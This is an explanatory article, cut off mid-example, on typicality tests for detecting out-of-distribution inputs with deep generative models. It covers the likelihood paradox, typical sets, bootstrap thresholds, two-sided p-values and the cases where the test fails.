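# Typicality tests for detecting out-of-distribution inputs with deep generative models

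## Why can a model rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than its own training data?

A typicality test is a statistical check on whether new data resemble the data a generative model was trained on. It compares an input's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability or density that the model assigns to it, with the usual values for ordinary data. A value that is too high or too low counts against the input. A team at DeepMind proposed the test in 2019 for deep generative models, which are neural networks that represent a probability distribution over data such as images. The team proposed it because a simpler check had just failed on these models.

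Both checks are forms of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of identifying inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct label doesn't (cartoons of cats instead of photographs of cats), from semantic shift, where inputs belong to classes that were absent from training. An example of semantic shift is showing an airplane to a network that sorts cats from dogs, which has no correct label to give but may still choose one with high confidence.

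### The low-likelihood rule

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, treated novel inputs as an important potential source of error in neural networks and demonstrated a quantitative measure of novelty on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Later authors trace a simple check to that paper. A user fits a density model p(x) to the training inputs, chooses a threshold τ, and distrusts any prediction for which log p(x) < τ. The reasoning is that a classifier was trained on few examples from regions of low density, so it has little basis for a decision there.

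In statistical terms, the rule tests a null hypothesis, the default assumption that the input comes from the training distribution. Its false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs it flags, and its power is the share of OOD inputs it flags. Raising τ increases both, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

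### How the models produce a log-likelihood

Bishop's recipe requires a density over whole inputs, and even a small colour image contains thousands of numbers. Deep generative models made such densities practical. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network to make the average log p(x) over the training set as high as possible. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) point out in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* that, in expectation, this also minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model. KL divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise.

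Three families of model matter here. A normalizing flow is an invertible map f from data to simple noise z, usually Gaussian. Its log-likelihood is exact:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, with z = f(x).

The first term is the density of the noise, and the second corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes volume around x. Glow, which Kingma and Dhariwal introduced in 2018, is a flow for images.

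An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from those before it in a fixed order. The log-likelihood of an image is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to the actual pixel values, and it is also exact.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a hidden code. The likelihood of the image is an average over all codes that could have produced it. That average takes too long to compute exactly, so the VAE gives a lower bound or an estimate from sampling.

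Some generative models fit none of these three descriptions. Generative adversarial networks give no usable likelihood. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) notes that diffusion models give a lower bound on the likelihood in their original form and a nearly exact value in a later, invertible form.

### The 2018 finding

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a fairly small Glow model on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used it to compute likelihoods for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs in the same format. They trained a second Glow on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and used it to score the handwritten digits of MNIST. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the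 negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a more likely image.

| Inputs | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar set (SVHN; MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One flat tone (grey; black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

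Rejecting inputs with low likelihood easily catches random pixels, but it misses the house numbers in SVHN, which the model rates as more likely than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on. The gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images is only about one bit per dimension, but each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the total is roughly 3,300 bits per image. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods sat to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so a few odd images did not cause the gap.

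PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same pattern, as did Glow models trained on CelebA (celebrity faces) and on ImageNet (a large, varied photograph collection). Averaging five Glows with different starting points changed almost nothing, and stopping training early would not have helped because the two likelihood curves never crossed. The volume term in the flow's formula accounted for most of SVHN's higher likelihood, but SVHN still scored higher when Nalisnick and colleagues forced that term to be constant across inputs. Around the same time, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) independently reported the same problem with Glow in *WAIC, but Why?*.

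The effect runs in only one direction between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, as expected for unfamiliar data. Some unfamiliar images also score low on a model trained on CIFAR-10. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà et al., 2019) reports that images of traffic signs received lower likelihoods than the training data. It also reports a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood, which is consistent with the high likelihood of SVHN's simple images of house numbers on plain backgrounds.

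Nalisnick and colleagues offered a partial explanation. They approximated the log-density by a quadratic around the average image, which CIFAR-10 and SVHN roughly share. The difference in average log-likelihood then depends on the curvature of the log-density and the difference between the two sets' variances. Where the log-density curves downward, the set with the smaller variance stays closer to the peak and has a higher average log-likelihood. SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, summed over pixel positions), so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it. They conceded that the approximation is crude, and they worked it out fully only for the constant-volume version of Glow. It predicted that pulling pixel values towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, and they found that it did for both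 sets.

The finding still holds for flows eight years later. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, applied the low-likelihood rule to a residual flow, a slightly later design than Glow, and measured an AUROC of 0.0256 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. This means the rule rates a random house number as more anomalous than a random photograph less than 3% of the time, which is far worse than guessing. The likelihood separates the two sets very well but ranks them in the wrong order.

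### Density, probability mass and the typical set

This result is puzzling partly because likelihood is easily confused with probability. For continuous data, p(x) is a density, and the probability of a region is the integral of the density over that region. A region's share of the samples therefore depends on its volume as well as its density, so a region with enormous density but almost no volume contributes almost no samples. Consistent with this, the follow-up paper *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) stresses that samples from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never look like house numbers, even though the model assigns house numbers higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

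Information theory has a name for the place where the samples do fall. The entropy of a distribution is the average negative log-likelihood of its own samples:

H = ∫ p(x) [−log p(x)] dx.

Take a sequence of N independent draws. The sequence belongs to the typical set if its average negative log-likelihood lies within a small margin ε of the entropy:

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) ≤ H + ε.

For large enough N, the typical set has probability greater than 1 − ε, so nearly every long sequence the distribution produces belongs to it. A sequence's average negative log-likelihood must fall between an upper and a lower limit for the sequence to be in the set. A sequence that only repeats the most likely value is usually excluded because its average is too small.

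A standard Gaussian in d dimensions makes this concrete. Each of the d coordinates of x is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1, and

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The density is highest at the centre and falls steadily outwards. But ‖x‖² is a sum of d squared coordinates, each with an average of 1, so for a sample it comes out close to d, and the distance comes out close to √d. With d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.4, and nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58. None comes anywhere near the centre. The volume available at distance r grows like r to the power d − 1, and up to about √d this growth outruns the fall in density.

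The entropy of this Gaussian is (d/2)(1 + log 2π). Subtract it from −log p(x) and most terms cancel, which leaves

|−log p(x) − H| = ½ |d − ‖x‖²|.

In 3,072 dimensions, the right-hand side is typically a few dozen for an ordinary sample and 1,536 at the centre. If the centre represents an all-grey image, that image has the highest density, yet the samples never resemble it.

The theorem is about long sequences, but the example uses single points. Nalisnick and colleagues justify this step by noting that a high-dimensional log-likelihood can itself be a sum over many dimensions, which can then be treated as repeated observations. This is exact for the Gaussian above but looser for photographs, where neighbouring pixels depend heavily on one another.

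Researchers conjectured in 2019 that deep generative models can assign high density to a region they almost never sample, and that the images of house numbers fall in such a region. Other researchers still dispute this and attribute the high likelihoods to errors in the models' density estimates. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an explanation similar to the 2019 conjecture, that out-of-distribution inputs can have high likelihood because the probability mass lies in a thin shell away from the mode.

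Entropy also gives an exact account of when the ranking flips. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the unfamiliar one and p for the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem split the difference in average log-likelihood as follows:

average of log p over P − average of log p over Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

The old rule works only if the left side is positive. Even with a perfect model, where KL(P‖p) is zero, the left side is negative whenever the entropy of P exceeds that of Q by more than KL(Q‖p), so a better fit to the training data would not by itself prevent the problem. This can happen, for example, when P consists of varied photographs and Q of simple images of house numbers.

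Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy, and scoring them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC of the low-likelihood rule rose steadily with the noise and came close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This fits the entropy account well but doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because the noise may also make the images a worse match for the model, which would increase KL(Q‖p).

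### Two thresholds instead of one

Flagging inputs whose likelihood is too high would work for SVHN house numbers on a CIFAR-10 model, where the ordinary low-likelihood rule has an AUROC of 0.0256. It would fail with SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. Kim and Yoon measured an AUROC of 0.9967 for the low-likelihood rule on that pairing, so the reversed rule would get almost everything wrong. Someone who deploys a detector can't choose between the two rules in advance, because they don't know whether unfamiliar inputs will have higher or lower likelihoods than the training data.

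Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed to guard both sides. Their test flags an input as OOD when its negative log-likelihood lies further than a threshold ε from the model's entropy:

|−log p(x) − H| > ε.

They knew of no earlier method that treated an abnormally high density as a warning sign. CIFAR-10 photographs average about 3.4 bits per dimension under a Glow model trained on them, where more bits mean lower density. Random pixels lie about 12.4 bits above that average, and a flat grey image lies about 2.8 bits below it. A test that measures distance from the average in either direction flags both with any threshold under 2.8 bits per dimension, whereas the older rule of flagging only low densities catches just the random pixels.

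## How does the two-sided test on a batch of inputs work?

Nalisnick and colleagues designed their 2019 test for a batch of M inputs that all come from the same source, such as M pictures from one camera. The user wants to know whether that source is the one that produced the training data. The model assigns each input a log-likelihood, and the test computes

ε̂ = | −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − Ĥ |.

The sum runs over the M inputs, and Ĥ is the training entropy, the model's average negative log-likelihood on its training set. If ε̂ is above a threshold, the test flags the whole batch as OOD.

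The formula is the definition of the typical set, with the batch as the sequence. A batch fits the theory better than a single photograph because M inputs from one source can be independent draws, unlike the pixels of a photograph. But the user has to make sure that all the inputs in the batch come from the same source. One input whose negative log-likelihood is 3,000 nats too low (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits) lowers the mean of a batch of ten by only 300 nats, and a second input that is 3,000 nats too high cancels the change.

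### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, a model has a training entropy of 7,000 nats and the negative log-likelihoods of ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 900. Their mean over a batch of M independent inputs then has a standard deviation of 900/√M. If the means roughly follow a normal distribution, 99% of ordinary batches have a mean within 2.576 standard deviations of 7,000, so a threshold of 2.576 × 900/√M gives a false positive rate of 1%.

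| Batch size M | Standard deviation of the mean | Threshold | Verdict on a mean of 6,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 2,318 | accept |
| 2 | 636 | 1,639 | accept |
| 10 | 285 | 733 | reject |
| 25 | 180 | 464 | reject |

A mean of 6,100 differs from the training entropy by 900 nats. About a third of ordinary inputs are at least that far away, so this is unremarkable for a single input. Ten ordinary inputs almost never average 6,100, because their individual deviations tend to cancel. With these numbers, the test starts flagging a mean of 6,100 at M = 7, where the threshold drops to 876 nats, below the deviation of 900.

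### Setting the threshold by resampling

Real likelihoods need not follow a normal distribution, so Nalisnick and colleagues took the threshold from data instead of a formula. They used the bootstrap, a method that imitates fresh samples by drawing repeatedly, with replacement, from a sample already in hand. The work before deployment has four steps:

1. Compute the log-likelihood of every training input, and average the negatives to get Ĥ.
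2. Draw K batches of size M, with replacement, from a validation set, which is in-distribution data that the model did not train on.
3. Compute the deviation ε̂ of each of these K batches from Ĥ.
4. Set the threshold at the 0.99 quantile of the K deviations, the value that 99% of them do not exceed.

After deployment, the test computes ε̂ for each incoming batch and compares it with the stored threshold. Each batch size M needs its own threshold because the deviations shrink as M grows.

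Nalisnick and colleagues set α = 0.99 and call α the significance level. That term usually refers to the false positive rate, which is 1% at this setting, so the standard notation would be α = 0.01. They also tried 0.95 and saw no notable difference in how many OOD batches the test missed, but kept 0.99 because it gave slightly fewer false alarms.

They set K to only 50, so the threshold is a noisy estimate of the 0.99 quantile. With 50 deviations, the usual interpolated quantile at 0.99 falls between the two largest. A new ordinary batch exceeds the largest of 50 comparable deviations about once in 51 times and the second largest about twice in 51, so the expected false positive rate is between 2% and 4%. The rates they measured, averaged over ten random splits of the data, ranged from 0 to 5% depending on the model, the training set and M. They reported that a larger K did not markedly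 change the results. Still, resampling only reuses stored numbers, so a K of several thousand would require almost no extra computation.

It is unclear how much the bootstrap test improves on a standard t-test, which compares the batch mean with Ĥ and needs no validation data. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, at M = 10, the t-test flagged 67% of the batches from one unfamiliar dataset and the bootstrap test flagged 69%. The bootstrap test sometimes did much better at M = 2. In one case with a PixelCNN, it flagged 56% of batches, compared with 23% for the t-test. Its false positive rate there was also higher, at 3% compared with 1%, so a looser threshold may explain part of the gain.

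The test's null hypothesis is that the batch belongs to the typical set, so the test accepts a batch whenever the evidence against this hypothesis is weak. Nalisnick and colleagues noted that safety-critical applications should use the opposite null hypothesis, that the batch is out-of-distribution. Such a test would need auxiliary data from outside the training distribution, and they left it to future work.

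### Why the threshold needs held-out data

A model usually gives its training inputs slightly higher likelihoods than new inputs from the same distribution. For the 2018 Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the difference between training and test images is about 240 bits, or 166 nats, per image. The mean negative log-likelihood of a new in-distribution batch therefore tends to be about 166 nats above the training entropy. A larger batch reduces the random variation around that value but doesn't shrink the gap.

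In the invented example, suppose that new in-distribution inputs average 7,150 nats instead of 7,000, and that M = 400, so the standard deviation of the batch mean is 45 nats. Without a validation set, the threshold would come from resampled training batches and be 116 nats. This is smaller than the 150-nat gap, so the test would flag about 78% of in-distribution batches. The deviations of validation batches include the gap, so they give a threshold of about 255 nats and bring the false positive rate back to 1%.

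But the repaired test is less sensitive to inputs that are too likely, the kind that the low-likelihood rule already missed, than to inputs that are too unlikely. It accepts any mean from 6,745 to 7,255 nats, and ordinary means cluster around 7,150. Inputs that are too unlikely therefore have to raise the mean by only 105 nats to reach the threshold, while inputs that are too likely have to lower it by 405.

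Using the validation average instead of the training average as the reference value would remove the lopsidedness. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tried this on single inputs with a continuous normalizing flow, which moves data to noise along smooth paths instead of through a fixed stack of layers. With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.790 to 0.803 against SVHN and fell from 0.421 to 0.420 against CelebA. One would expect such small changes at M = 1, where a gap of one or two hundred nats is small compared with the spread of individual likelihoods. By the reasoning above, the choice should matter more for large batches. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, relied on this result and took their reference value from validation data when they applied the score to electrical recordings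 of the brain.

The size of the validation set limits how far a user can trust the false positive rate. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the limit for single inputs. Take n independent held-out scores and record, for every possible threshold, the share of scores below it. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these shares lie within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true ones. Nalisnick and colleagues used 5,000 validation images. For n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.019, so a threshold set for 1% false positives could have a true rate as high as 2.9%. Batches make the position worse, because 5,000 images yield only 200 separate batches of 25, and bootstrap batches beyond that number necessarily share images.

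Bomatter and colleagues used the same inequality to prove that held-out data control the false positive rate of their detector, which examines a flow's latent noise. They point out that this is true even if the flow fits the data badly. A poor model should make the detector miss more OOD inputs, but it doesn't make it flag a larger share of ordinary inputs. The same holds for the typicality test if its threshold comes from held-out data.

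### What the test costs

Nearly all of the test's computation is evaluating likelihoods. The user computes one likelihood for each training and validation input before deployment, and one for each new input afterwards. Testing a batch then takes only an average, a subtraction and a comparison, so the computation per decision grows in proportion to the batch size, M.

The time needed to compute a likelihood depends on the model. Glow and similar flows need one pass through the network, whereas a continuous flow requires solving a differential equation. Bomatter and colleagues report about 6 minutes per 1,000 images on an L40S graphics processor. At that rate, their 45,000 training images take four and a half hours, compared with about 20 hours to train the model, and a batch of 25 takes 9 seconds.

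Nalisnick and colleagues compared their test with several alternatives that need more computation. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of likelihoods instead of just the mean, has to sort the batch and takes time proportional to M log M. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the batch with the training data directly, so its computation grows with the size of the training set, and the user must keep that data available after deployment. Kernelized Stein discrepancy requires gradients of the model, and its computation grows with the square of M. Nalisnick and colleagues judged the last two too computationally demanding for an online system that handles natural images.

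The test doesn't need an exact likelihood. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies the same statistic at M = 1 to a diffusion model, using a bound in place of the log-likelihood. The comparison still makes sense if the reference value uses the same bound, because any constant offset cancels in the subtraction.

### Two estimates of the entropy

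The typical set is defined in terms of the model's own entropy. There is no formula for the entropy of a complicated network, but a user can estimate it by generating many samples from the model and averaging their negative log-likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues compared this Monte Carlo estimate with the average over the training data, which statisticians call the resubstitution estimate. The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged with each estimate. NotMNIST is a set of letters in many typefaces.

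| Glow trained on | Batches from | M | Reference from training data | Reference from model samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 10 | 69% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST (held out) | 25 | 1% | 6% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 2 | 78% | 29% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20% | 16% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 74% | 73% |

The sample-based reference won in only one setting, MNIST batches of size 2 under the FashionMNIST model. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed its poor results mostly to the generated samples, whose likelihoods varied more than those of real data. They expected the estimate to improve as generative models imitated their training data more closely.

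A misplaced reference can produce a rate of 0%, even though ordinary batches should trigger the test about once in a hundred times. For example, samples from the invented model with a training entropy of 7,000 nats might average 7,600, which becomes the reference. If we ignore the gap between training and validation data, ordinary validation batches at M = 10 then deviate from the reference by about 600 nats, and the threshold rises to about 1,262. The test accepts every mean between 6,338 and 8,862. An unfamiliar source that averages 8,000 therefore passes, although the test would have flagged it with the training reference, where its deviation of 1,000 nats exceeds the threshold of 733. A source that averages 7,600 scores as more typical than the real data.

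### Testing against the model or against the data source

Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes*, gave a more general reason for the failure of the sample-based reference. They worked on sequences of event times, such as server logs and earthquake records, but their argument applies to images as well. It separates two null hypotheses that are easy to confuse:

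- In a goodness-of-fit test, the null hypothesis is that the input came from the model, a known distribution.
- In an OOD test, the null hypothesis is that the input came from the source of the training data, an unknown distribution from which the user has only samples.

Goodness-of-fit testing and OOD detection would be equivalent if the model were perfect, which no trained model is. Both can use the same statistic, calculated with the same model, but they differ in which values count as normal. A goodness-of-fit test takes the normal range from samples that the model generates, while OOD detection has to take it from real data. To illustrate the difference, Shchur and colleagues fitted a model to earthquake sequences from one region of California, then plotted the statistic for the training sequences and for sequences generated by the model.

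On this view, a goodness-of-fit test should be centred on the average log-likelihood of model samples, but an OOD test should not. Shchur and colleagues use this to explain why the training average works better as the centre for OOD detection. Nalisnick and colleagues had reported that result empirically and attributed it to imperfect samples. The two explanations are compatible, because the distinction between the two tests would disappear if the model's samples were perfect.

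A large-batch calculation supports this explanation. As M grows, the mean negative log-likelihood of a batch from the data source approaches the cross-entropy, the average negative log-likelihood under the model of samples from the source. The cross-entropy generally differs from the model's entropy, so if the reference comes from model samples, ε̂ for ordinary data approaches a positive value instead of zero. Nalisnick and colleagues' proof that ε̂ tends to zero assumes that the batch comes from the model. The training average is called the "training entropy" but estimates the cross-entropy, so the means of ordinary batches approach it, apart from the small gap between training and validation data.

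Shchur and colleagues argue that the 2019 test is really a goodness-of-fit test. This criticism fits the way Nalisnick and colleagues described the test, since their null hypothesis refers to the model's typical set, but it fits their recommended procedure less well, because that procedure takes its centre from training data and its threshold from validation data. The sample-based variant takes its centre from the model and its threshold from real data. This is consistent with the table, where the false positive rate rose only from 1% to 6% while the power against NotMNIST fell from 100% to zero.

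### Skewed likelihoods and two-sided p-values

Shchur and colleagues also object to the absolute value in the formula, which treats a value 900 nats too high as just as strange as one 900 nats too low. This is reasonable if the likelihoods of ordinary inputs are spread symmetrically around their mean, but they may not be. If one tail is longer than the other, a deviation that is common on the long side may be very rare on the short side.

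They propose a two-sided p-value instead. For a statistic s, such as the log-likelihood, and an input x,

p-value = 2 × min{ Pr(s ≤ s(x)), 1 − Pr(s ≤ s(x)) },

where the probabilities refer to ordinary data. The test finds the share of ordinary data on each side of x, takes the smaller share and doubles it. The doubling is necessary because the test looks at both ends. An input is OOD if the result falls below the chosen false positive rate.

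To estimate the shares, Shchur and colleagues count the training scores below and above s(x), add 1 to each count, and divide by the number of scores plus 1. Adding 1 prevents a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite sample could justify. Their published code leaves out the factor of 2. This omission doesn't change the ranking of inputs or the AUROC, but a threshold of 0.01 on the code's output would give about 2% false positives instead of 1%. Held-out data would be safer than training data for the counts, for the reasons given earlier.

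The method also works on batches if the user keeps the K bootstrap means and not just their absolute deviations, but it needs a larger K. The smallest possible p-value from K resampled batches is 2/(K + 1), which is 3.9% for K = 50, so a test at the 1% level needs a K of at least 199.

Statisticians have long argued over this choice. Kulinskaya (2008), in *On two-sided p-values for non-symmetric distributions*, holds that two-sided tests are well defined only for symmetric distributions. She traces the doubling rule to a 1946 letter by the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wanted to give departures in either direction equal prior weight. Her main objection to measuring distance from a centre is that the result depends on the scale. For example, |s² − σ²| and |log(s²/σ²)| both measure how far the sample variance s² lies from the hypothesised variance σ², but tests based on them are not equivalent.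 Similarly, a typicality test on densities would flag different inputs from one on log-densities, even though both scales put the inputs in the same order. The doubled p-value is the same on either scale because tail shares depend only on the order.

One of her examples applies directly to typicality. It uses the chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of ‖x‖² for a five-dimensional standard Gaussian. The mean of ‖x‖² is 5, and a point's deviation from the entropy is ½|5 − ‖x‖²|. A point close to the centre might have ‖x‖² = 0.5, and a point far out might have ‖x‖² = 13.

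| Point | Deviation from the entropy | p-value from absolute deviation | Doubled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre, ‖x‖² = 0.5 | 2.25 nats | 0.099 | 0.016 |
| Far out, ‖x‖² = 13 | 4 nats | 0.023 | 0.047 |

Fewer than 1% of samples fall as close to the centre as the first point. The absolute deviation also counts the 9% of samples that lie at least as far from the mean on the other side, where ‖x‖² is at least 9.5. At the 5% level, the absolute deviation therefore accepts the point near the centre, whereas the doubled p-value rejects it. This is a weakness of the absolute deviation, because the typicality test is meant to catch inputs of unusually high density. The doubled p-value is less sensitive in the long upper tail, where it is twice as large as the p-value from the absolute deviation, though here it still rejects the far point.

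Whether doubling increases power overall depends on the direction of the departures. Zhou and Wright (2014), in *Hypothesis testing at the extremes*, compared the two kinds of p-value in simulated tests of correlation with 50 observations each. The two had the same power when the null distribution was symmetric, but when it was skewed, the doubled version had more power on average across positive and negative effects of the same size. They add the condition that the investigator must have no prior reason to expect one direction over the other, which is usually true in OOD detection.

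Skew matters less as the batch grows. The skewness of a mean of M independent values is the skewness of one value divided by √M, so in the five-dimensional example it falls from 1.26 for a single point to 0.40 for a batch of ten. For a Gaussian, higher dimension also reduces skewness, to about 0.05 in 3,072 dimensions, but photographs are not Gaussian, so a user would have to check a histogram of their likelihoods for skew. The correction is therefore most useful for single inputs, although Bomatter and Gouk score single two-second segments of brain recordings by absolute deviation.

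## Which batches does the test detect, and which can it never detect?

Nalisnick and colleagues tried the test on the dataset pairs on which the low-likelihood rule had failed. For each dataset, they divided 5,000 test images, separate from the 5,000 used to set the threshold, into batches of size M. The table shows the share of these batches that the test flagged, averaged over the ten random splits.

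| Model and training data | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (held out) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
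| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flags every batch of ten SVHN house-number images, at a false positive rate of about 1%. The test also works in the reverse case, where Glow is trained on SVHN and assigns unusually low likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs.

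The results depend on the model as much as on the data. With the VAE, the test nearly always detects a batch of just two NotMNIST letters. With Glow, it detects every NotMNIST batch only when the batches contain 25 letters. With PixelCNN, it flags NotMNIST batches no more often than in-distribution ones.

### What the competing tests compare

The t-test gave results similar to those of the typicality test in most settings. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the batch's likelihoods and that of the training likelihoods. It can therefore detect a difference in spread or shape even when the means agree, which is why Nalisnick and colleagues call it the stronger test. When they trained Glow on ImageNet and tested it on batches of 25 CIFAR-10 images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged 89% of the batches, compared with 74% for the typicality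 test.

At M = 2, however, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged no batches, even where the typicality test flagged 98% or more. This is probably because software computed the p-value with the usual large-sample formula, which always gives a result above 0.01 for a sample of two, no matter how extreme the values are.

Maximum mean discrepancy and kernelized Stein discrepancy use more than the likelihoods. Both use the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the image, which measures how the log-likelihood would change if each pixel changed slightly. With the kernel that Nalisnick and colleagues chose, maximum mean discrepancy amounts to comparing the average gradient over the batch with the average over training data. Kernelized Stein discrepancy checks whether the gradients satisfy an identity that holds on average when the data come from the model, so it needs no training data for comparison.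 The results below are for a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST and batches of 25.

| Test | What it compares | MNIST | NotMNIST | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | Mean log-likelihood | 100% | 1% | 5% |
| t-test | Mean log-likelihood | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Whole distribution of log-likelihoods | 100% | 1% | 4% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Gradients in the batch and in the training data | 59% | 100% | 6% |
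| Kernelized Stein discrepancy | Gradients in the batch and the model itself | 70% | 99% | 5% |

The likelihood-based tests miss NotMNIST completely, while the gradient-based tests catch nearly all of it but do worse on MNIST. The gradient-based tests are not a safe replacement, because under Glow the kernelized Stein discrepancy test, which is gradient-based, flagged none of the NotMNIST batches of 25, while the typicality test flagged all of them. Another baseline, which runs the test on a flow's latent noise, was just as uneven.

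### Three pairs that the test missed

PixelCNN with NotMNIST is one of three failures that Nalisnick and colleagues report. The likelihood histograms of the letters and the clothing overlap almost completely under this model, so even the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test cannot distinguish them.

The test also did poorly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches at M = 150. It may just need larger batches. If the likelihoods of both sets are roughly normal with equal spread, a rate of 20% implies that their means differ by about 0.14 standard deviations, and batches of about 750 images would raise the rate to 90%.

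The test seems unable to detect the third case at any batch size. The likelihood histograms of CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peak at nearly the same value under a Glow trained on CelebA faces. When Nalisnick and colleagues computed ε̂ over whole datasets, it was smaller for the CIFAR images than for held-out faces. Any threshold that rejects the CIFAR images therefore also rejects the faces, so separating them requires statistics beyond the mean likelihood. The overlap was less severe under PixelCNN and the VAE.

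### Why a larger batch may not help

The CelebA result makes more sense once we work out what ε̂ approaches as the batch grows. Suppose the inputs come from a source Q, and write p for the model. The mean negative log-likelihood of the batch approaches the cross-entropy of Q under p, which the decomposition in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* separates into a divergence and an entropy:

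−(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) → KL(Q‖p) + H(Q).

If the test uses the model's own entropy H(p) as its reference, then

ε̂ → | KL(Q‖p) + H(Q) − H(p) |.

The limit is zero whenever H(p) − H(Q) = KL(Q‖p), which means the source Q has lower entropy than the model by exactly the divergence. Q can satisfy this and still be very different from the model. Since the divergence is positive, only a source with lower entropy than the model can go completely undetected.

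*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding* (Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case. Let p be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is 1 everywhere there, so every input has a negative log-likelihood of 0, which is also the entropy of p. A person would find a thousand numbers between 0.50 and 0.51 very suspicious, but ε̂ is exactly 0 for them. If they are uniform on that short interval, their divergence from p is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, and their entropy is −4.6 nats, so the two cancel.

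A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the numbers themselves, rather than their likelihoods, would easily detect this batch. Abolfazli and colleagues add that this test is hard to extend to many dimensions because cumulative distributions depend on how one arranges the dimensions.

### A source that no batch size exposes

The same thing can happen in d = 3,072 dimensions, the number of dimensions in a CIFAR-10 image. For an invented example, let the model p be the standard Gaussian, and let Q be a Gaussian with mean μ at distance 48 from the origin and variance 0.25 in each coordinate.

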